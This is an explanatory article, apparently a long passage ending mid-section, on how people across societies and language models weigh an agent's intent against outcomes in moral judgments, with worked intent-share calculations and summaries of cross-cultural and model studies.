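# How language models weigh intent against outcome, and whose culture the weighting reflects

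## What does it mean to weigh intent against outcome?

When people judge someone's action, they consider both what the person meant to do and what happened. The two usually agree, but in accidents and failed attempts they conflict, and a judge must give one more weight than the other. Psychologists have studied this weighting for decades and find that societies differ in how much intent counts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce moral ratings. They learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it English, which raises the question of whether their ratings weigh intent and outcome as English-speaking Westerners do, and whether instructions or further training change that weighting.

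### Four versions of one story

Researchers usually study this with a short story in four versions. In the best-known example, a woman named Grace gets coffee for a friend and puts a white powder in the cup. Grace either believes the powder is sugar or believes it is poison, and it really is one or the other. The two possible beliefs and two possible facts give four combinations, so this is called a "two-by-two design". An intent-outcome vignette is any short story that varies intent, outcome or both, and ends with a request for a moral rating.

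*Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, which used a German translation, sets the scenario in a chemical plant and gives the four versions roughly the names in this table. The last two columns show how two invented judges rated the wrongness of each version on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Version | Grace believes | The powder is | The friend | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
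| Intended harm | poison | poison | dies | 9 | 9 |
| Attempted harm | poison | sugar | is fine | 8 | 5 |
| Accidental harm | sugar | poison | dies | 4 | 7 |
| Neutral act | sugar | sugar | is fine | 1 | 1 |

The text gives only a character's belief, and readers infer the intention. Young, Scholz and Saxe (2011) point out in *Neural evidence for "intuitive prosecution"* that when Grace thinks the powder is poison in their own versions of the stories, readers assume she probably wanted to poison her friend.

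A and B agree on the two cases where intent and outcome match and disagree on the two where they differ. Two quantities measure this disagreement. The intent effect is how much harsher the average rating is when intent is harmful than when it is innocent, with outcome held fixed. The outcome effect is how much harsher it is when harm occurs than when it does not, with intent held fixed.

Intent effect = [(intended − accidental) + (attempted − neutral)] ÷ 2

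Outcome effect = [(intended − attempted) + (accidental − neutral)] ÷ 2

Intent share = intent effect ÷ (intent effect + outcome effect)

For judge A, harmful intent adds 5 points when the friend dies (9 − 4) and 7 when the friend is fine (8 − 1), so the intent effect is the average, 6. The death adds 1 point if Grace meant harm (9 − 8) and 3 if she did not (4 − 1), so the outcome effect is 2. The intent share is 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.75. The same steps for judge B give an intent effect of 3, an outcome effect of 5 and an intent share of 0.375.

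The interaction is the difference between the two gaps that went into each average. It is −2 for both judges, which means that harmful intent adds two points less when somebody has died than when nobody has. If the interaction were zero, the effects of intent and outcome would simply add up. Its size varies in real data. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports a clear interaction, though a smaller one than the effects of intent and outcome themselves, while the experiments described below found almost none.

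The share is a crude index. If one adds the two effects together, the mixed cases cancel and only the distance between intended harm and the neutral act remains, so the formula reduces to

Intent share = ½ + (attempted − accidental) ÷ [2 × (intended − neutral)]

A share above one half therefore means only that the judge rates a failed attempt as worse than an accident. Another judge might give 9, 6, 2 and 1 in the order of the table. This judge, quite unlike judge A, forgives accidents almost entirely and is fairly lenient on failed attempts, yet the share is again 0.75. The interaction does reflect the difference, since it is now +2. The share also becomes erratic when a judge barely distinguishes intended harm from the neutral act, because the denominator is then close to zero. When a study publishes the four averages, they are more informative than the share.

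### Wrong, blameworthy, punishable

Judges A and B rated wrongness. Had someone asked them how much Grace should be punished, their numbers might have looked quite different.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) introduces the problem with two men who drink at the same bar and lose control of their cars on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Many people feel that the two men acted equally wrongly, but many of those people would hesitate to give them equal sentences.

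To test whether that feeling is general, Cushman recruited visitors to a research website and had each of them read eight stories. In one, Jenny is in a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman split intent into belief and desire, so the stories varied three things: whether Jenny believes the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants to burn it, and whether the hand gets burned. Separate groups of 160 people each answered one question on a seven-point scale: "How wrong was [agent]'s behavior?", "How much blame does [agent] deserve?", a question about punishment, or one about permissibility. The table gives the percentage of the variation in ratings that each factor explained; interactions and error make up the rest.

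| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Permissibility | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| Blame | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| Punishment | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Whether anybody got hurt hardly affected judgments of wrongness. It affected judgments of blame and punishment a good deal, although what Jenny believed and wanted still counted for more. Belief outweighed desire on every question, which makes sense because serving a guest a cake you think is poisoned is wrong even if you bear the guest no ill will.

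Explained variation grows with the square of an effect, so these percentages must be converted before they can be read as intent shares. Taking square roots, and adding belief and desire together as harmful intent, gives rough shares of 0.88 for wrongness, 0.69 for blame and 0.72 for punishment. Cushman did not make this conversion, and it relies on the finding that the factors hardly interacted, but it shows how much one change of wording can move the index within a single population. Comparing a model with a group of people therefore means little unless both answered the same question.

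Cushman's explanation is that two processes produce these judgments. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the mental state behind it. Judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment draw on both. A further experiment confirmed an odd prediction of this account. In one version of the story, Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. People assigned Jenny less blame and punishment in this version than when the partner walked away unhurt. On Cushman's account, the injury prompts people to look for its cause, and finding that Jenny didn't cause it makes them judge her less harshly. When there is no injury, they don't look for a cause and judge her only on her malice. It is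 hard to see why a single process that combined intent and outcome into one verdict would produce this difference.

### Harsh on accidents, or harsh on carelessness?

Judge B gave accidental harm a 7. Several psychologists and philosophers think a bad result can also change what people believe about how careful the agent was. They therefore think it is often a mistake to infer from a rating like this that the judge cares about the dead friend and not much about what Grace had in mind.

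Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, told American participants about a mother who leaves her two-year-old standing next to a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him standing where she left him. Among people who read only one version, the death raised punishment ratings by 0.79 standard deviations and ratings of wrongness and blame by about half as much. Among those who read both side by side, 89 percent rated the mothers' behavior equally wrong and 87 percent rated them equally blameworthy, but only 64 percent gave them the same punishment.

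When people see one version alone, the gap seems to come partly from how they judge risk and negligence. In a follow-up with 566 participants, Kneer and Machery found that the outcome didn't affect what people thought the mother knew or believed, but it did affect how dangerous they thought the situation was. Readers of the tragic version put the chance of an accident at 59 percent on average, against 47 percent for the others, and agreed more strongly that the mother should have seen a high risk, which is a judgment of negligence. In a replication with a toymaker who fails to test paint for lead, a mediation analysis (a statistical estimate of how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step) found no significant direct effect of outcome on wrongness or blame after accounting for perceived risk and negligence, but a direct effect on punishment remained. *Outcome effects, moral luck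 and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports much the same pattern for a farmer who skips flood protection for her workers' lodgings, with perceived risk and negligence accounting for only about a third of the effect on punishment.

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, varied carelessness as well as outcome. In their story, a man comes home, hears noises upstairs and kills an intruder in the dark, who turns out to be either a burglar or an innocent family friend. Participants gave him 2.0 more points of punishment on an 11-point scale for killing the friend than for killing the burglar, and perceived negligence mediated 1.66 of those points. In a second experiment, the burglar got away unharmed, and in some versions the man was unarmed and only called out, and the friend died by falling down the stairs.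 When the man was unarmed, the outcome had no significant effect on judgments of punishment, blame or wrongness. When he was armed, it had a large and partly direct effect on punishment. Most people punished him severely only if he had been careless and somebody had died. The outcome's effects on blame and wrongness still came largely through inferences about his negligence and, to a lesser degree, about how far he had caused the death.

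The psychologist Mark Alicke and others have objected that people may want to blame someone for a death, and then call the agent careless to justify the blame. A mediation analysis cannot rule this out because it relies on correlations. The case of the unarmed man is better evidence against the objection. If a death were enough to trigger blame, people should have blamed him more when the friend died, but they did not. Nobes and colleagues still allow that judgments of blame and carelessness may influence each other, and both of their experiments use the same story.

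Nobes and colleagues also disagree with Kneer's group about whether people are making a mistake. Kneer and Skoczeń attribute people's higher risk estimates after a bad outcome to hindsight bias, which shrinks when an expert in the story states the actual risk. Nobes and colleagues think readers who learn of the friend's death are sensibly updating, because until then they had not considered that the noise upstairs could be anyone but a burglar. Both could be partly right. An accident is some evidence that a situation was dangerous, but as Kneer and Machery point out, law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk at the time of acting, so a better estimate of the danger does not automatically mean the agent was more careless.

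Judgments of blame resemble judgments of punishment in Cushman's data but judgments of wrongness in the later studies. Nobes and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions explains the difference. "How much blame does she deserve?" prompts people to think of blame for the injury, and if there was no injury, there is nothing to blame her for. Participants in the later studies judged how blameworthy the agent was for the action itself.

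Judge B's 7 is ambiguous. B may be responding to the death itself, or may think that a person who spoons an unidentified white powder into a friend's cup in a chemical plant ought to have checked it. In the second case, B pays close attention to Grace's state of mind, but for carelessness rather than malice, and the share of 0.375 is misleading. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to ask about negligence separately or add the agent's precautions to the four-version story. Nobes and colleagues raise the same doubt about studies that compare societies.

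Negligence cannot explain everything in B's column, though. B also gave attempted harm 5 and intended harm 9, and Grace was trying to kill someone in both versions, so carelessness is hardly relevant. The experiments with the bath, the paint and the intruder bear on the lower half of the table, because their agents meant no harm (or, in the intruder's case, none to an innocent person). In *Mental states*, a recent review, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) likewise give inferred negligence a large role in judgments of unintended harm, while keeping a direct effect of outcome, especially on punishment.

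### The Knobe effect

Intent weighting is easy to confuse with the Knobe effect, which is people's tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad but not when it is good. Kupfer and colleagues summarize this as the result of a 2003 study in which the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about side effects that an agent foresees but does not aim for, such as a profitable business policy's effect on the environment.

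Grace's story specifies what she believes, and the rating shows how much that belief counts. In Knobe's stories, people rate the intent itself, and their answer depends partly on whether the outcome is good or bad. Someone who shows a strong Knobe effect could have any intent share, high or low, so finding the effect in a language model does not measure how the model weighs intent.

Intent and outcome could still get mixed up if a bad result led readers of an ordinary vignette to see more malice in the agent. This seems to have happened very little in the experiments above. Whether the child drowned did not change what people thought the mother knew or believed, and in the first intruder experiment perceived intention accounted for hardly any of the outcome's effect.

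### Putting the stories to a model

Nearly all of these findings come from a narrow range of people. Kneer and Machery accepted only participants with American internet addresses, and five in six people in the first intruder experiment described themselves as British. Psychologists call such populations WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

A researcher can run the same design on a language model by entering one version of a story with the question, recording the rating, and repeating this with the other three. The formulas apply unchanged. Accidents also remain ambiguous, because a high rating for accidental harm may reflect either the death or an inference of carelessness.

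A base model has been trained only to predict text. A fine-tuned model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences, so comparing the two can show whether that training changed how the model weighs intent against outcome. A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person of a given nationality or culture, which lets researchers compare its ratings with those of people who live in that country or culture.

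## How much does the weight of intent differ between human societies?

Psychologists widely assumed that people everywhere take an agent's intentions into account, but until 2016 nobody had tested this experimentally in a small-scale, non-Western society. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented the same stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight are small communities that live by hunting and gathering, herding, fishing or small-scale farming, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The other two, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian farming village of Storozhnitsa, are Western.

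### One act, with and without intent

Each participant heard four stories, each about a different violation: a man strikes someone in the face, takes another person's bag, poisons a village well, or eats a food that people in that society disapprove of. He acts deliberately in one story and by accident in another, for instance because he trips or mistakes the bag for his own. The other two stories leave out his intention and give only a motive, either for doing it, such as an old quarrel with the man he strikes, or for not doing it, such as wanting to make a good impression on him. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what other people would think of him.

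The three ratings rose and fell together, and a motive made about as much difference as an explicit intention. Barrett and colleagues therefore pooled the ratings and sorted the stories into "high intent" (deliberate, or with a reason to act) and "low intent" (accidental, or with a reason not to). In their model, high intent made the odds of a rating harsher than any given point on the scale about 5 times as high. For example, if half of people called a low-intent act very bad, about 83 percent would call the same act very bad when the intent was high.

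The multiplier varied widely by violation, from 20 for theft to 7 for poisoning the well and only 1.5 for the forbidden food, where the effect just missed statistical significance. It also varied by society. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa distinguished most sharply between high and low intent, while on Yasawa and among the Himba intent made no significant difference overall. The Himba result is weak evidence because only 24 Himba took part. Yasawa had 66 participants, the largest group in the study.

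The model also estimates how much societies vary around the average. On its logarithmic scale, the average effect of high intent is 1.62, with a standard deviation of 0.51 between societies. High intent would multiply the odds by about 3 (e to the power of 1.11) in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by about 8.4 (e to the power of 2.13) in a society one standard deviation above it. The 83 percent in the example would become 75 percent in the first society and 89 percent in the second. Two standard deviations below the average, high intent would still multiply the odds by 1.8.

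Societies therefore seem to differ a good deal in how much intent matters, and much less often in whether it matters at all. These figures are rough, because ten societies are few for estimating a spread and the standard error of the average implies a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 12 for the multiplier.

### Excuses that travel and excuses that don't

In a second set of stories, a man strikes another man and has one of five excuses. He is defending himself; he has to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire; he has a history of mental illness; he thinks he is stopping a fight, but the two men are only playing; or he believes, unlike the rest of his community, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy.

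People nearly everywhere accepted self-defense and the fire as excuses, and often rated the blow as neutral. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even approved of self-defense. The odds of a harsher rating were 25 times as high for the other versions, taken together, as for these two. Mental illness and the mistaken fight largely excused the man in the two Western places, but not at all on Yasawa. His unusual moral beliefs did not excuse him anywhere. Barrett and colleagues describe these results as holding in every society. However, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (2020) and report that nobody collected answers to these stories from the Himba, so the results cover nine societies.

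Barrett and colleagues conclude that a strong version of the "moral intent hypothesis" is false. This version holds that people in all societies consider an agent's reasons in most moral judgments, especially when someone gets hurt. The Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans gave intent little or no weight in some of the most harmful cases, such as the poisoned well. The data support a weaker version, in which reasons for action play some part in moral judgment everywhere, but how large a part varies. For example, the Yasawans barely distinguished deliberate from accidental harm, but they still excused a man who struck in self-defense.

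### What the ten-society study can measure

Barrett and colleagues measured how much a lack of intent mitigates a harm that has occurred. They held the act fixed and varied only the agent's reasons, and their stories include no failed attempts, so none of these numbers is an intent share.

The "low intent" category also combines two kinds of case. In one, a man takes a bag because he thinks it is his own, which is an innocent mistake. In the other, he takes a bag after seeing that it contains nothing of value, so he may well be stealing, though with little to gain. The two contrasts had statistically similar effects, which justifies pooling them for some purposes, but the pooled number does not measure only how people treat accidents.

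In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), on the Cognition and Culture website, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that "bad action", "on purpose" or "punishment" has a similar enough meaning in ten languages to compare the ratings numerically. He pointed out that the Yasawans had given much the same mild answer to every story, regardless of the violation or the intent, and suggested that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also takes place among strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Earlier fieldwork there had found that villagers consider it more acceptable to steal from luxury resorts than from one another. Sperber wanted ethnographers to work out first how people in each place think about accidents and intentions, and then design experiments around that.

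Clark Barrett, who led the study, replied in the comments that experienced ethnographers had helped write the stories and that the team had checked the translations by translating them back. He added that people who called an act very bad also wanted the man punished and expected others to think badly of him, as they would if they were making moral judgments. But he granted that some or even all of the variation might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories. Thom Scott-Phillips, another commenter, asked whether one could grant that and still claim substantial variation in moral judgment itself.

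The data on accidents alone can't answer that question well. The data on excuses help a little, because people who always pointed to the middle of the scale would not have judged self-defense differently from an unprovoked blow. Sperber's worry is more serious for the food taboo. In Los Angeles the forbidden food was dog meat, and participants there were close to neutral about eating it, knowingly or not. If people don't mind an act, a lack of intent can't make them judge it less harshly. The small multiplier for food may therefore reflect the choice of foods as much as the weight of intent.

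### All four versions in Fiji

The best evidence on Yasawa comes from a later study that used the full design, *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019). It compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors the British brought from India as indentured laborers, and 561 Canadians and Americans. Its stories about theft, poisoning and other violations made explicit what the agent knew, believed or wanted.

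North Americans and Indo-Fijians rated a failed attempt as clearly worse than an accident. On a scale from −2 to +2, Yasawans instead rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts and gave them 0.15 points more punishment, although the difference in punishment narrowly missed significance. Yasawans did not ignore intent, since they rated deliberate, successful harm as worse than either.

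McNamara and colleagues published the differences between the four versions, which are enough to calculate the intent effect, outcome effect and intent share for each group, though they did not do so themselves. The effects in the table are in points on their scale.

| Group | Question | Intent effect | Outcome effect | Intent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | badness | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
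| Indo-Fijians | badness | 1.67 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| North Americans | badness | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Yasawans | punishment | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Indo-Fijians | punishment | 1.23 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| North Americans | punishment | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

McNamara and colleagues describe Yasawans as more focused on outcomes, which is correct relative to intent. But in absolute terms, outcome changed the Yasawans' ratings less than it changed the Indo-Fijians'. The Yasawans' weighting of intent relative to outcome is low mainly because intent changed their ratings so little.

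McNamara and colleagues also warn against comparing raw ratings across groups, since some groups may use more of the scale than others. The share is less affected, because if one group's ratings are a compressed version of another's, both effects shrink by the same factor and the share does not change.

The groups also disagreed about whether the accidents were accidental, which is a harder problem to remove. When asked whether the agent had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans placed the accidents almost exactly in the middle of the scale, while the other two groups rated the same events more than a full point closer to "accident". McNamara and colleagues mention a possible reason: people on Yasawa may doubt that accidents are ever entirely accidental. Villagers there believe in sorcery, and attribute some illnesses and deaths to the hidden intentions of people around them. Part of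 the small intent effect on Yasawa could therefore reflect a different belief about what the agent meant, rather than a lower weight on intent. Oddly, the Indo-Fijian group rated the outcome of accidents as slightly positive for the victim, which probably shrinks their outcome effect.

### Are other minds off limits?

McNamara and colleagues chose these groups to test whether norms of "opacity of mind" reduce the weight of intent. Ethnographers have often described these norms in the Pacific, according to which nobody can really know what another person is thinking and people should not speculate about it. Yasawans hold such norms and Indo-Fijians do not, although both live in the same country and define people largely through family and community. On the badness question, the Indo-Fijians' share was the same as the North Americans', which suggests that a communal way of life is not enough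 to reduce the weight of intent.

A second experiment, with 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students, tested whether the weighting could be changed directly. Before each judgment, participants listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them. Yasawans also did this for local ancestor spirits. After listing thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than after listing actions, and assigned them nearly one point more punishment. Their ratings of accidents did not change significantly. By the same calculation as before, listing thoughts instead of actions raised their intent share from 0.43 to 0.57 for badness and from 0.49 to 0.62 for punishment. Neither list had much effect on the Canadians' judgments.

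A short exercise is enough to make Yasawans give intent more weight than outcome. This counts against the idea that they lack the concepts, or that the stories confused them. McNamara and colleagues think people on Yasawa simply pay less attention to minds when they judge behavior. But no group in the experiment skipped the exercise, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from thinking about thoughts and how much from thinking about actions.

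### Kinship

Opacity-of-mind norms cannot explain differences among societies that lack them. Curtin and colleagues proposed an explanation that could apply to all ten societies in the 2016 data, kinship intensity, which is roughly how far family ties organize social life. At each site, an ethnographer who did not know the study's purpose answered questions about customs such as marriage between cousins, clans, and collective ownership of land. Three coders turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

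| Society | Country | People in the 2016 study | Kinship intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | United States | 39 | 0.01 |
| Storozhnitsa | Ukraine | 28 | 0.09 |
| Shuar | Ecuador | 35 | 0.20 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 32 | 0.22 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 29 | 0.25 |
| Karo Batak | Indonesia | 31 | 0.40 |
| Martu | Australia | 18 | 0.41 |
| Himba | Namibia | 24 | 0.55 |
| Sursurunga | Papua New Guinea | 20 | 0.66 |
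| Yasawa | Fiji | 66 | 0.85 |

People in societies with more intense kinship distinguished less between high-intent and low-intent acts. For each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity, the gap between judgments of the two shrank by 0.30 standard deviations. It shrank most for theft (0.53) and least for the forbidden food (0.11, not significant). Judgments of high-intent acts were about equally harsh at every level of kinship intensity, but people in kin-based societies were estimated to judge low-intent acts more severely.

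Curtin and colleagues offer several reasons why this might be so. Where people depend on relatives they cannot replace, and everyone knows everyone's obligations, guessing at motives may add little to people's ability to predict what others will do. Outcomes are also easier to agree on than intent. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, both clans can see that the victim is dead, but the killer's relatives will call it an accident and the victim's relatives will call it murder. A rule that ignores intent removes that dispute. Finally, people may think less about the minds of outsiders, and strong kinship makes more people outsiders. The data do not test any of these mechanisms.

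The data also support the correlation less firmly than the published interval (0.22 to 0.39) suggests. The model lets average harshness vary by society, but assumes that kinship explains all the differences between societies in the effect of intent. With only ten societies, that assumption makes the interval too narrow. The individual societies also fit the correlation only loosely. The gap between judgments of high-intent and low-intent acts was 1.80 standard deviations in Storozhnitsa, 1.35 in Los Angeles and 0.08 on Yasawa, but 0.85 among the Sursurunga, who have the second-highest kinship score. Curtin and colleagues describe both Yasawans and Sursurunga as judging the two kinds of act similarly harshly, which fits the Yasawans much better than the Sursurunga. However, the correlation barely changes when they drop Los Angeles, the only city, or account for droughts, floods and other natural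 hazards.

Curtin and colleagues also searched an archive of ethnographies for strict liability, meaning rules that base the penalty on the outcome and give little or no weight to intent. Of 146 societies, 38 had enough information to classify. Strict liability was clearly present in 16, partly present in 10 and absent in 12. Among the Yi of China, for example, a man accidentally killed a relative's son, and his clansmen decided that he must die. Such rules appeared among foragers, herders and farmers, so Yasawa is not an isolated case. But three quarters of the cases concerned deaths, and the estimated link with kinship was too imprecise to count as support. An increase of one standard deviation in kinship intensity was associated with 40 percent higher odds of strict liability, with an interval from 34 percent lower to more than three times as high.

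Kupfer and colleagues accept in their review that kinship plays a role, but note that people with strong kin ties still argue about motives when it matters. Among the Turkana, East African herders who raid cattle, people discuss whether a deserter acted out of cowardice before they punish him. Kupfer and colleagues also describe all eight small-scale societies in the 2016 study as having dense kinship, but the kinship scores of the Shuar, Tsimane and Hadza are closer to that of Los Angeles than to that of Yasawa.

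### Culture or context?

All of these explanations depend on the assumption that a society has some overall tendency to weigh intent heavily or lightly. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Clark Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe reject this assumption. They think the differences between cultures concern particular kinds of act and particular reasons for judging them.

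The same group of people can weigh intent in some cases and ignore it in others. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet the same people distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbor's bucket by accident, which calls for an apology and a replacement, and breaking it on purpose, which brings a village assembly and extra damages. Americans also tend to disregard intent when someone breaks a speed limit or has sex with a person below the age of consent, and they hold a trucker more liable for an unforeseeable accident on a business trip than on a private one.

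Barrett and Saxe doubt that opacity of mind, the view that people can't know what others are thinking, means indifference to others' thoughts. Among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, parents talk to their children about lying and deceit much more often than North American parents do. When people there say that only God knows a man's reasons, they may be warning one another not to believe the reasons he gives.

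Barrett and Saxe also reread the 2016 figures, in which the effect of intent varied about as much between violations (variance 0.25) as between societies (0.26). They take a third, larger figure, 0.64, as a sign that context within societies matters much more than culture. But that figure describes how harshly each society judged each violation regardless of intent, so it has little bearing on the dispute. A more relevant figure is 0.23, Barrett and colleagues' estimate of how far the effect of intent depended on the combination of society and violation. On these numbers, culture, context and their combination each account for about the same amount of variation in the effect of intent.

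Other parts of the same data set support Barrett and Saxe better. Societies disagreed about how much intent matters far more for theft than for poisoning or striking, and not at all for food, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture has one general setting for intent. The variation between excuses was about four times as large as the variation in how particular societies departed from the common pattern, so people in different places largely agreed on which excuses are good.

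Some apparent differences in the weight of intent may instead be differences in what people consider negligent. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may judge even an accidental poisoning harshly because they think nobody should put anything into a shared well without being certain what it is. Neither the ten-society study nor the Fijian one included questions about carelessness, so perceived negligence could explain any of the harsh judgments of accidents in both.

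The idea that people disregard intent when judging violations of food or sex taboos has also lost some support. Earlier American studies had found this pattern, and Barrett and Saxe treat it as common to many cultures. But Kupfer and colleagues report that when more recent experiments, including one in Iran, made intent equally clear for disgusting and harmful acts, participants gave it equal weight in judging both.

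Kupfer and colleagues combine the two sides in what they call a facultative account. People everywhere can work out what others intended, but doing so takes effort and can cause trouble, so they do it when they expect it to be worthwhile. Dense kinship, scarcity and danger make it less worthwhile, or make excusing someone seem riskier, and local norms develop accordingly. This account fits the finding that Yasawans easily changed their judgments after thinking about thoughts. But it could also fit many other results, and it would be hard to prove wrong with so few societies measured.

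### Large societies

There is less evidence on large non-Western countries than one might expect. Barrett and colleagues cite a 1983 comparison in which urban Japanese gave intentions less weight than urban Americans did. Curtin and colleagues report the same conclusion from a 1992 book on the two countries, and argue that schooling cannot explain the difference because both populations are well educated.

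Religion may matter too, even within one country. Barrett and colleagues mention a study in which American Christians weighed intentions more heavily than American Jews did. *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility* (Plaks, Fortune and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment comparing Hindus with Protestants. The two groups punished an intentional killing equally, but Hindus punished an unintentional killing more than Protestants did. Curtin and colleagues found a similar pattern across small societies, where people agreed about high-intent acts and differed over low-intent ones.

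Plaks and colleagues asked whether cultures attend to different aspects of intent. Their participants read about Barbara, who has planned to poison her husband at dinner. In one version, she is thinking at the crucial moment about killing him, but he dies of an allergy to another dish. In another, she deliberately pours the poison that kills him, but killing him is not at the front of her mind. The first version emphasizes her larger aim, and the second emphasizes her control over the act.

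A study compared 156 students in Toronto with 203 in the Chinese city of Changchun. The Canadians held Barbara more responsible than the Chinese did when her aim was prominent, but when her control was prominent, the Chinese ratings were, if anything, higher. A second study found the same pattern for South Asians and North Americans. The different proportions of men in the first study, 78 percent of the Chinese sample and 37 percent of the Canadian one, are unlikely to explain its result. In two further studies, American men gave more weight to the aim than American women did, so having more men should have made the Chinese ratings more like the Canadian ones.

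A single number for the weight of intent would miss this difference, because two groups could care equally about Barbara's state of mind but disagree about which part of it makes her responsible. Her husband dies in every version, and so do the victims in the study comparing Hindus and Protestants. Neither study can therefore provide an intent share for China or South Asia to compare with those from Fiji and North America.

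## How do language models judge accidents, attempts and intended harms?

Researchers who test language models have mostly varied only one part of the four-version design: what the agent knew, what the agent wanted, how hard the agent tried, or how things turned out. Their results show how models respond to each factor, but they don't provide an intent share.

### What the agent knew

In the broadest recent test, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) wrote stories in Chinese and English in which several people contribute to a harm. In one, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier who takes the order both know, but the platoon leader picks that building anyway and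 the workers get hurt. The model rates each person's responsibility as high, medium, low or absent, then rates their blame the same way.

The stories vary in whether a person acted deliberately, acted freely, knew or should have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. "Deliberately" means only that the person meant to perform the act, so the platoon leader's order is deliberate even if the leader did not want anyone to get hurt. Foreknowledge is the closest equivalent to Grace's belief about the powder. Harm occurs in every story, so the test includes accidents but no failed attempts.

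Two psychology experts supplied the human answers, and Yu and colleagues kept only the 7,639 questions on which the two agreed. Of 32 models, Grok-4.3 came closest to the experts, giving exactly their answer 58 percent of the time. Its ranking of the people within a story correlated with theirs at 0.63 on average. The experts had agreed on 86.8 percent of questions before filtering, so Grok-4.3 matched them much less often than they matched each other, even though it was scored only on questions where they agreed. Two experts are a small panel, and they may know the psychological theories behind the stories and answer accordingly.

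Yu and colleagues also trained probes on five small open models. These are simple classifiers that read a property of the story from a model's internal activations. The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction each probe had identified. If a model uses information about whether an act was deliberate, pushing toward "deliberate" should increase blame. The pushes had the expected effect in all five models for deliberateness and duty. For foreknowledge, they reliably changed both kinds of judgment in the Llama models but only judgments of responsibility in the Qwen models. These tests are evidence that the models use the information, but they don't measure its weight, because they count how often a judgment moves in the expected direction and not how far it moves.

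### Responsible, but not penalized

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that when a patient didn't know the risks of an unhealthy habit, language models lowered their ratings of the patient's responsibility more than people did. The experiment used stories adapted from an earlier study of how people think kidneys for transplant should be allocated. In each story, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. Patient B either knew the risks, didn't know them but could easily have found out, or had no access to the information.

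On this evidence, models give innocent ignorance more weight than people do. But the case is unusual because Patient B's behavior mainly harms Patient B. Someone who is strict about carelessness toward others may be more forgiving when people harm only themselves.

Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models held Patient B about as responsible for the unhealthy behavior as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42 for people. But most people chose to give the kidney to Patient A, while the models usually preferred to decide at random and rated it unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behavior. Extended reasoning brought most model families' responsibility ratings closer to people's, but if anything it made the models more inclined to decide at random. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that this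 preference reflects a stable moral commitment rather than a failure to think the problem through.

The near-identical averages are for the models as a group, and individual models may differ more from people. Wording also affected models more than people. Models were much less likely to say that Patient B was "at fault" for missing out on the kidney than "responsible" for it, while people made no comparable distinction. If models generally tend to avoid letting anyone suffer for past behavior, they may give low punishment ratings for accidents even when they don't judge the agent innocent.

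### Effort or results?

In the kidney study, models seem more attentive than people to the agent's state of mind. An experiment on teamwork suggests the opposite. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked ten models to credit or blame two contestants who try to lift a box together. A contestant's strength is the greatest force that person can exert, and effort is the percentage of that strength the person uses. The lift succeeds if the forces the two contestants exert add up to at least the weight of the box.

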